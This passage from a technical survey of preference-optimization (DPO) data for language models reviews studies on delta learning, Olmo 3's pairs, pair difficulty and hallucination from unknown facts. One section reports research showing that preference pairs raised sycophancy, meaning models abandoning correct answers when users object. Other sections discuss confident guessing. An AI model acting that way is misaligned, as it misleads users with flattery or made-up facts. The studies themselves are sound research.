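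The movement also has a sideways part, made of the teachers' errors. Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher with the true arrow. Training helps at first if

κ = (a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) − a₀s > 0

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. Randomly chosen directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles, so s is usually close to zero and the first term wins. For the student and teachers above, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to improve the student. The guaranteed gain grows with the square of κ. A bigger difference between the teachers therefore helps more, and a better student has less to gain.

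The length of training matters as much as the direction. If the three models' errors are at right angles to one another, the student improves from 80% to about 80.2% before the teachers' errors outweigh its gains. With endless training, it would end at 57%, below both teachers. If instead the two teachers err in the same direction, still at right angles to the student's error, most of their errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student peaks at about 87% and settles at 85%. This invented case suggests why two models from one family might make good partners, though real ones may also share errors with the student, which is the unfavorable case for s.

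The theorem's setting is much simpler than language model training. Its loss has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows. There are only two labels, and the student can always produce either, so the theorem does not cover responses a model cannot produce. Nothing in the setting corresponds to style. The theorem also predicts that almost any positive difference helps, so it cannot explain why preferring a 72B model's answers to a 14B model's did harm.

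### Olmo 3 puts the method into production

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for its next family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 preference pairs for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The team filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, because they thought mistakes in rejected answers might provide a useful contrast.

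The table compares DPO on these pairs with SFT on the chosen answers alone, starting from the same 7B development model.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Student before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
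| AGI Eval (exams) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

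SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven, with the largest gains in mathematics and code, but lowered MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. IFEval fell the most, ending below its score after SFT.

Qwen3-32B beats the student on every benchmark in the table, so going by the pattern in the 21 pairings, SFT on its answers should have helped. The Olmo team conjectures that the answers were worse than the data the student had already seen, which included reasoning by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That may be true, but the benchmark scores do not show it. In the counting task described earlier, correct solutions from stronger models also harmed a competent student, so a good answer can be a bad target for imitation. Whatever the cause, Qwen3-32B's answers harmed the student when used alone and helped when paired with rejected answers.

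The team also reports that DPO raised the student's chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, and concludes that DPO extended what the model can solve by reasoning. This is close to the sampling test of reach, but it cannot fully distinguish new abilities from rare ones made more frequent. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, and raising the 1% to 3% raises that chance to 62%.

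The advantage lasted into the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A 7B model that went straight from SFT to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning averaged 71.9. A model that had DPO first averaged 72.7 before reinforcement learning and 74.1 after it. Its IFEval score also recovered, from 75.9 to 82.3. The two routes tied on a few benchmarks. All these figures come from single runs.

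For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, the team first tried to update the *Tulu 3* recipe, in which a judge model rates responses from a pool of models. Using a newer judge and stronger models in the pool brought no improvement over the data for the previous Olmo generation.

| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 51.9 |
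| Previous generation's data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge, stronger pool | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| Lowest-scoring answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

The team's explanation is that the models in the pool had all become so good that the chosen and rejected answers no longer differed enough. Making the rejected answers worse helped where improving the chosen answers had not, which agrees with the results from the 21 pairings. About two thirds of the combination's lead over delta learning alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, so the lead is less general than it appears from the averages.

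AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores levelled off or fell after around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. The levelling off and decline resemble the theorem's limit on training. The pairs also taught the model to write longer answers, because Qwen3-32B tends to write more than the 0.6B model, so for conversations the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model was more concise and scored lower in mathematics, but it ended up ahead after reinforcement learning.

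Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, had to adapt the recipe for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When they trained the model on the Olmo 3 Think pairs, its accuracy fell below the level before DPO, although the same recipe had caused no such drop in an ordinary model. They traced the drop to the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the subnetworks. DPO changed the top-ranked subnetwork for 54% of tokens with the mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. With the mechanism off, DPO improved the answers and preserved reasoning, so the pairs themselves probably didn't cause the drop.

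### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A fixed pair of teachers can also pass on an unintended difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested had answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B Instruct abandoned its correct answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% in its final version.

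To find the source of the rise, they repeated DPO on each part of the data separately. The Qwen3-32B-over-0.6B pairs alone gave a rate of 38.1%, and the pairs picked by GPT-4.1 gave 21.1%. SFT on all the chosen answers gave 21.3%, so most of the rise depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. They then had other teachers answer the same prompts.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model gives way | Rejected model gives way | Student after DPO |
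|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 8B over 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

Qwen3-32B complies 13.6% of the time, and the student trained to prefer its answers complied almost three times as often. The student also exceeded its teacher in the experiment with bold sections. Llama 8B, the most compliant teacher in the table, had hardly any effect when paired with another compliant model. Across 15 pairings, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' compliance rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This fits DPO's theoretical optimum, which depends on how much more often the chosen source shows a behavior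 than the rejected source does.

The ratio doesn't fully explain the results. Qwen3-14B gives way less often than the 4B model, yet preferring its answers doubled how often the student gave way. Preferring the 32B model's answers over the 4B model's also had a much larger effect than preferring them over the 14B model's, although the ratio is smaller. Perhaps a large difference in general ability accounts for some of the effect.

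The pairs do not appear to reward giving way to the user. Only 4% are conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of which shows the fault. A judge model rated the chosen and rejected answers about equally agreeable. When exactly one of the two endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only about 11% of the time. The behavior must therefore have spread from other differences between the teachers, through parameters the network shares across prompts.

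The increase depends on how the user objects. When the challenge named a specific wrong option, the student gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it, so there was little room for a rise. Qwen3-0.6B, which resisted challenges well in the table, gave way to 59.1% of these, slightly more than Qwen3-32B. The study covers only one kind of conversation and only students of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

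The team used the model's internal activations to rank pairs by their likely contribution to the behavior, but deleting up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs did not reduce the rate. Six other preference losses gave rates between 32% and 45%. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the behavior but cut the student's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions from 56% to 39%.

Changing the teachers worked better. The *Tulu 3* model, whose pairs came from a pool of models and a judge, gave way 11.4% of the time before DPO and 7.0% after. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers to its prompts with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate after DPO was 27.0%. They recommend choosing teachers that give way at similar rates, or letting a judge select from a large pool. The second option would have lowered Olmo 3's average score, since judged pairs alone averaged three points less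 than the combination in the comparison of preference data.

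## Better preferred answers against harder pairs

In the 21 pairings of Qwen models, making the chosen answers better than the student's own added little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the same student model, the *Tulu 3* 8B SFT model, but found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the hardest pairs make a model worse, and they argue that this happens even when the pairs are labeled correctly.

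### Raising one side at a time

For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gathered five responses from existing datasets and Mistral models. It ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst using a reward model's scores. One series of training runs always used the best response as the chosen one, and the other always used the worst as the rejected one. The AlpacaEval scores below are length-controlled to correct for judges' preference for long answers.

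| Benchmark | Before DPO | Low over worst | Best over worst | Best over high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12.7 | 25.8 | 36.5 | 33.6 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 79.0 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

Using the best answers instead of low-scoring ones as the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Using the worst answers instead of high-scoring ones as the rejected responses raised it by only 2.9, even though this lowered the average reward of the rejected answers by 5.3, while the first change raised that of the chosen answers by 4.0. On GSM8K and IFEval, worse rejected answers helped slightly more than better chosen ones. The paper reports that scores on every benchmark rise steadily as the chosen answers improve, but the GSM8K score fell from 79.3 to 78.6 when medium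 answers replaced low ones.

Low-quality chosen answers can do harm. In a smaller set of runs with 4,603 Open Assistant 2 prompts, they lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, while the best chosen answers lowered it only to 72.3.

Improving the chosen answer without changing the rejected one also widens the gap between them, so the team built six more UltraFeedback datasets to separate the two effects.

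| Chosen answers' mean reward score | Gap to rejected | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

Better chosen answers raised AlpacaEval scores by 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers was about 3.5, and by 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. Better chosen answers also raised MMLU by 1.4 to 3.0 points and GSM8K by 0.7 to 2.8, while a wider gap hardly changed either. The paper cites another comparison in which a wider gap seems to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the wide-gap datasets also had better chosen answers.

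These results are compatible with delta learning if every gap was already wide enough, since Geng and colleagues found that gains level off once the gap reaches a certain size. How the team picked the answers may also matter. A reward model probably scores answers somewhat like AlpacaEval's judge does, so taking the highest-scoring of five answers favors those the judge will rate highly. Always preferring a 72B model's answers does this less directly.

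### Adding the student's own answers

The origin of the rejected answers mattered more than their quality. In another experiment, the team used the student's own answers as the rejected answers for 10% of the prompts. With the best chosen answers, AlpacaEval rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, though TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Changing this tenth of the rejected answers raised AlpacaEval more than replacing all the high-quality rejected answers with the worst ones. Using the student's answers for 20% of the prompts gave about the same AlpacaEval score, 39.2.

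With weaker chosen answers, the same change raised AlpacaEval only from 25.8 to 27.7. The real gain may be smaller, because the chosen answers were the medium ones, and the run that preferred medium answers over the worst ones had scored 26.7. The team concludes that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen answers but cannot make up for poor ones. The squeezing effect may be one reason for the benefit, since lowering the probability of an answer the student would actually write is safer than lowering that of an improbable one.

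### Does chosen quality set a ceiling?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also claims that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the trained model can become. Geng and colleagues' results with weak pairs contradict this. Their student model got better at arithmetic by learning to prefer the answers of a model that was worse at arithmetic than the student.

The paper's own formula for the optimal policy does not imply a ceiling either, because it depends on the ratio between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose a student is right 76% of the time, while the chosen answers are right 66% of the time and the rejected answers 50%. The odds of being right are then 1.94 times as high for the chosen answers as for the rejected ones. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the student's odds by 1.94, which gives an accuracy of 86%.

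A ceiling does follow if the student writes the rejected answers and β = 1, because the optimum is then the distribution of the chosen answers. A ceiling is also plausible when the current policy keeps supplying new rejected answers, since DPO then comes close to SFT. The claim therefore fits the teacher-over-student recipe better than it fits pairs from two outside models. In the experiments, better chosen answers tend to produce better students, but the experiments never compare a student with the models that wrote its chosen answers, so they cannot show a ceiling.

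### Ranking pairs by difficulty

Gao and colleagues first tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 training runs of four models. For each pair, they recorded the step after which the model reliably favored the chosen answer. The order of the pairs was much the same in every run, which suggests that some are consistently harder than others.

Testing every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) switches to held-out loss, the DPO loss on a pair for a model trained on other pairs. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93. A held-out loss above 0.69 means that training on the other pairs moved the model towards the rejected answer. The paper notes that a lower loss means a wider margin. Held-out loss therefore measures how well a model can tell a pair's answers apart after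 learning from other pairs.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs sorted from easy to hard. Win rates rose at first and fell once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval's prompts by 9.4%, as judged by a reward model. Training on only the easiest half worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

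Three checks on Mistral-7B tested other explanations for the decline. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent it, so most of those labels were probably not wrong. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help either, which counts against the idea that the model forgot the easy pairs when the data changed. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed nor delayed the decline.

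The check on labels is the weakest, because if a quarter of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would make three quarters wrong. Gao and colleagues say that some of the most difficult pairs are probably mislabelled. In one pair, the user asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer only punctuates it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast.

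Pairs of medium difficulty, around the point where performance starts to fall, look more like a test of ability. One involves adding 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another involves translating from Japanese into Filipino. In the printed examples of easy pairs, the rejected answers are all full of giggling and bouncing, so a model could sort them by style alone. In one of the hardest pairs, the preferred answer is gushing and the rejected one is a plain "Yes". A model that had learned from the easy pairs to avoid gushing would get this pair wrong, however capable it was.

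The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on growing shares of a 7,000-pair dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. The wrong labels were the same for all three models, so they would not explain the different peaks on their own, although larger models might tolerate them better. The peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

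### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned the ranking into a training method, Selective DPO:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a separate model on each half with DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss. For UltraFeedback, this was the easiest half.
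4. Train a fresh copy of the SFT model on those pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

Ranking the pairs with a 3B model also helped a 7B student, but slightly less than ranking them with copies of the student itself. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B scored 27.1 with Selective DPO and 15.1 with ordinary DPO, while Llama-3-8B scored 24.9 and 18.2. All four models did worse on arithmetic with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

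| GSM8K score | After SFT | After DPO | After Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop in Mistral's score. The filter removes much of the mathematics from the training pairs, and the trained model often states the right result in a conversational form that the test does not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6. If the first reason is right, some of the pairs that lowered the AlpacaEval score also helped the model keep its ability in mathematics.

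The AlpacaEval gains have not fully held up. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as judge. For Llama-3-8B, the method raised the ordinary win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. This could be because the method tends to produce longer answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

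### Telling answers apart and writing them

A best-over-worst pair has a good chosen answer and is usually easy to tell apart, so it fits the advice of both studies. A best-over-high pair is a better test because it combines a good chosen answer with a narrow gap. Its average gap is only 2.3, against 3.6 for a low-over-worst pair, yet it gave the better AlpacaEval score (33.6 against 25.8). So a narrow gap does not cancel the benefit of a good chosen answer. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to difficulty, because Gao and colleagues found that the gaps of their easy and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

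Neither study measured whether the policy could have produced the chosen answer. The two Mont Blanc answers are easy to tell apart by style, so Selective DPO might keep that pair even if the policy could never work out the figure of 84 °C. Two nearly identical refusals are hard to tell apart, even if the policy could easily write both.

The results for different model sizes come closest to measuring whether a model can produce the chosen answers, since a 14B model can presumably write more of them than a 3B one. But the larger model is also better at judging which of two answers is right. To separate these abilities, one could sample the policy on each prompt, group the pairs by how often its samples reach the same result as the chosen answer, and compare groups with the same held-out loss.

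### Pairs with a small margin

Pang and colleagues define difficulty more simply, as the difference between a judge model's ratings of the two answers. When they trained on 5,000 pairs at a time, pairs with larger differences gave better results. Their method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the clearer pairs, then with SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differ least.

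With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO scored 14.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO, but it scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark. The AlpacaEval gain also disappeared when Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest to imitate errors in the ratings, which lowered MixDPO's score to 8.7.

They suggest that small-margin pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, but their own comparisons give this little support. Removing the pairs with the worst CHES scores should reduce displacement, yet it gave a score of 8.1 when they kept 90% of the data and 6.2 when they kept half. Three losses designed to prevent displacement scored between 4.3 and 4.6. All of these scores are below that of ordinary DPO, though the settings may not have suited every method.

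Another test used 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating. Llama's score fell from 3.7 to 2.7 after training on pairs of good answers and to 2.9 after training on pairs of bad ones. Mistral's score rose from 2.4 to 4.2 with good answers and to 3.3 with bad ones. When the rejected answers were equally good, good chosen answers helped Mistral slightly and Llama not at all. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality matters much less than the difference within a pair, which broadly agrees with delta learning.

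Papers also disagree about which pairs a model learns more from per update. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that a much better chosen answer gives a cleaner gradient. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) in effect argues that a model soon learns such pairs, after which they get almost no weight and pairs with more similar answers are more informative. Both can be right at different stages of training. All pairs start with the same weight, but later the hard pairs, including any mislabeled ones, dominate the updates. This could explain why performance fell late in Gao and colleagues' sorted runs.

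### Judged answers and checked answers

Judges' ratings changed much more than scores on tests with fixed answers. The table shows the change in points. Every row except the last uses length-controlled AlpacaEval.

| Change | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chosen answers instead of low ones | +10.7 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| Selective DPO instead of DPO, Mistral-7B | +12.0 | +2.0 | −15.9 |
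| Selective DPO instead of DPO, Llama-3-8B | +6.7 | +0.5 | −6.1 |
| MixDPO instead of DPO, Mistral-7B | +2.5 | +2.2 | +8.0 |
| MixDPO instead of DPO, Llama-3-8B | +5.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| SFT and DPO on a 7B teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +13.4 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The student had more room to improve on AlpacaEval than on GSM8K, which explains part of the difference. In the first row, it was losing 74% of its AlpacaEval comparisons but failing only 21% of GSM8K problems. Better chosen answers removed 14% of those losses and 5% of those failures. The remaining difference could come from style, or from improvements in helpfulness that neither MMLU nor GSM8K measures. The gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA make it unlikely that better chosen answers changed only style. For Selective DPO, the fall in GSM8K score and the weak result on retesting make style a more likely explanation.

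The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on daDPO, which applied the teacher-over-student recipe to small Qwen models as well as pruned ones. Their new method adds the teacher's probabilities to the loss. If T(y|x) is the teacher's probability for a response, the margin becomes

m = β₁ {log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)]} + β₂ {log [π(c|x) / T(c|x)] − log [π(r|x) / T(r|x)]}

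The second part stays negative until the student favors the chosen answer as strongly as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher's gap between the two log-probabilities starts 50 larger than the student's, and β₁ and β₂ are both 0.1. Once the student has closed half the distance, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 has a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, while daDPO has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. With daDPO, the student therefore keeps learning from a pair for longer, which may help when style changes faster than substance.

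With a 7B teacher that scored 93.1 on AlpacaEval, daDPO raised the 1.5B student's score from 65.5 to 81.5, compared with 78.9 with SFT and ordinary DPO. On GSM8K, where the teacher scored 82.4, the student slipped from 53.1 to 52.4 with either method. A 0.5B student improved from 37.8 to 45.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 31.8 to 30.5 on GSM8K. It did better on AlpacaEval with the 7B teacher than with a 1.5B or 32B one. The 32B model scored only about two points higher than the 7B on AlpacaEval, so the student had little more to gain from it on this measure, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 32B model's answers were also further from what the student would write.

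In 300 test conversations, GPT-4o preferred the 1.5B student's answer 161 times and its teacher's 119 times. But the student was 30 points behind the teacher in arithmetic. The training prompts came from general chatbot conversations, which may have given the student little arithmetic to learn from. Still, a developer who relied only on GPT-4o's preferences would have concluded that the student was now better than its teacher.

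## Preferred answers that state facts the model does not know

A model trained to prefer answers that give a mountain's exact height may start making up heights when it does not know them. Researchers call these confident false statements hallucinations, and some suspected early on that training a model to copy a better-informed author encourages them.

### The guessing argument

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, made the argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate an expert, as SFT does. An expert who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask questions, so the model learns to ask just as rarely. Where it lacks the expert's information, it can keep up the imitation only by "taking a guess at the remaining relevant info" and then acting as if it had observed it. In symbols,

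P(x) = Σₕ P(x|h) P(h)

where x is the expert's action and h is the missing information. Sampling from P(x) is the same as drawing h from the model's own beliefs and then acting on it with full confidence. If the model thinks three heights are equally likely, it will state one of them as fact and be wrong at least two thirds of the time. The post extends the point to reasoning: a model that is worse than the expert at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely.

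John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarized. If a model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training on that answer teaches it to output what it knows. If it has never come across the title of the film about Han Solo, training on the correct title teaches it to answer without knowing. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to hallucinate more for this reason. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument but added that training on an unknown answer is harmful only if the model generalizes from the example instead of just memorizing it.

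These early statements are about imitation, and all three authors expected reinforcement learning to discourage guessing because invented answers would score badly. A reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models hallucinated more after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. DPO could discourage or encourage guessing, depending on whether its rejected answers are wrong guesses or honest admissions of ignorance.

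### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. In one dataset, the chosen response always gives an answer and the rejected response always hedges. The model learns to answer every question and gets up to 40 wrong. In another dataset, the choice depends on what the model knows. The right answer is chosen over a hedge on questions like the 60 it can answer, and a hedge is chosen over a wrong answer on questions like the 40 it can't.

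| Pairs (invented figures) | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score at +2 right, −3 wrong, 0 for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers over hedges | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched to the model's knowledge | 60 | 0 | 40 | 120 |

Both models score 60 on a benchmark that counts only right answers, and the first would score higher if any guesses happened to be right. With the scoring in the last column, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

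Under the formula for DPO's theoretical optimum, a response that appears on the rejected side but never on the chosen side ends with a probability of zero. In this example, chosen answers from a weak model that always answered would therefore eliminate hedging as thoroughly as those from a strong one.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument with SFT on Google's PaLM 2-S, using short questions such as where a certain place is. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size.

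The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Until it had learned them, removing them from the data made little difference to accuracy. As it learned them, accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. With half the training facts unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0% and dropped to 38.8% after 50 passes. Training only on unknown facts did more damage, lowering accuracy on questions the original model had consistently answered correctly from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%.

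Facts the model sometimes got right were the most useful for training. Training on them alone gave 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, so facts that are somewhat hard for the model to recall can still be good training material.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 declined, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong when it was trained on the original answers. Matching the data to the model's knowledge removed most of the errors but, unlike in the invented example, also removed some right answers.

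In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model learned to guess between those letters when it did not know the answer. On unfamiliar test questions, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, while on familiar ones it still favored the correct letter.

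When Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions and labeled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity, it abstained equally often on easy and hard questions. To teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, the labels therefore have to be on unfamiliar examples.

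Reward models can also guess when scoring unfamiliar claims. One that Kang and colleagues trained on biographies by GPT-3.5 greatly overrated claims about unfamiliar people, while one trained on Llama's own biographies did not. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% with the first.

### Preferring better-informed biographies

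Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested it. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The team trained the model on these biographies and tested it on 183 other people. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that an outside source supports.

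| Training | Chosen | Rejected | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT | From memory | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | With documents | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, more factual | From memory, less factual | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | With documents | From memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with documents were much better, with a FActScore of 55.4, yet training the model to prefer them made it far worse. The same model wrote both biographies in each pair, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. After training, the model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with about 36 from memory and 35 with documents before, so it did not just copy the length of the preferred texts. It seems to have learned to add specific claims and, like the model trained on bold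 sections, exceeded both sides of its training pairs.

However, the two DPO runs also differ in how the preferred answer was chosen. When both answers in a pair were written from memory, the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. In the other run, the answer written with documents was always preferred, so any trace of the documents in its wording would reveal which answer that was. The safety pairs built from GPT-4o's answers had the same confound. A fairer comparison would use pairs in which both biographies were written with documents, and prefer the one with the higher FActScore. Unknown facts are the most likely cause of the damage, but this experiment does not isolate them.

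Lin and colleagues then trained Llama-2 70B to follow instructions in general. They used human-written answers for prompts such as requests for stories, and the model's own answers for prompts that called for facts. The model's FActScore for biographies was 49.5 after this training, compared with 44.7 after SFT on only human answers, and it followed instructions about equally well with either method.

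Preference training could still add errors when the model wrote all the responses itself. Lin and colleagues took a model trained on human answers and used DPO to make it more helpful, with the model judging its own responses. False claims per biography rose from 26.8 to 35.0, and true ones from 21.1 to 24.6. They attribute the increase in false claims to the preference for long, detailed answers. With the full recipe, which added pairs ranked by factuality, the final model made 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones per biography.

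### Known claims in newer models

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the recipe's SFT stage to a newer model, Qwen 3 4B, and found no benefit. The FActScore for biographies was 33.4, compared with 34.1 when they used human answers. A model does not necessarily know the facts in an answer it wrote, because its answers include things it has made up.

They did better by checking each claim in the human answers. Another model wrote five questions about the claim, and the base model answered each one twice. They then cut any claim the base model could not recall consistently. The share of supported claims in the trained model's biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model declined to write about 252 of 500 people, and its total number of supported claims halved.

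Becker and colleagues varied only the proportion of known claims in the training answers. Every version of the data had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims | Refusals, of 500 | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made almost no difference, so the harm did not grow steadily as it had in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a model can learn to refuse unfamiliar questions only if the other training answers do not keep stating unfamiliar facts.

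### New facts without the damage

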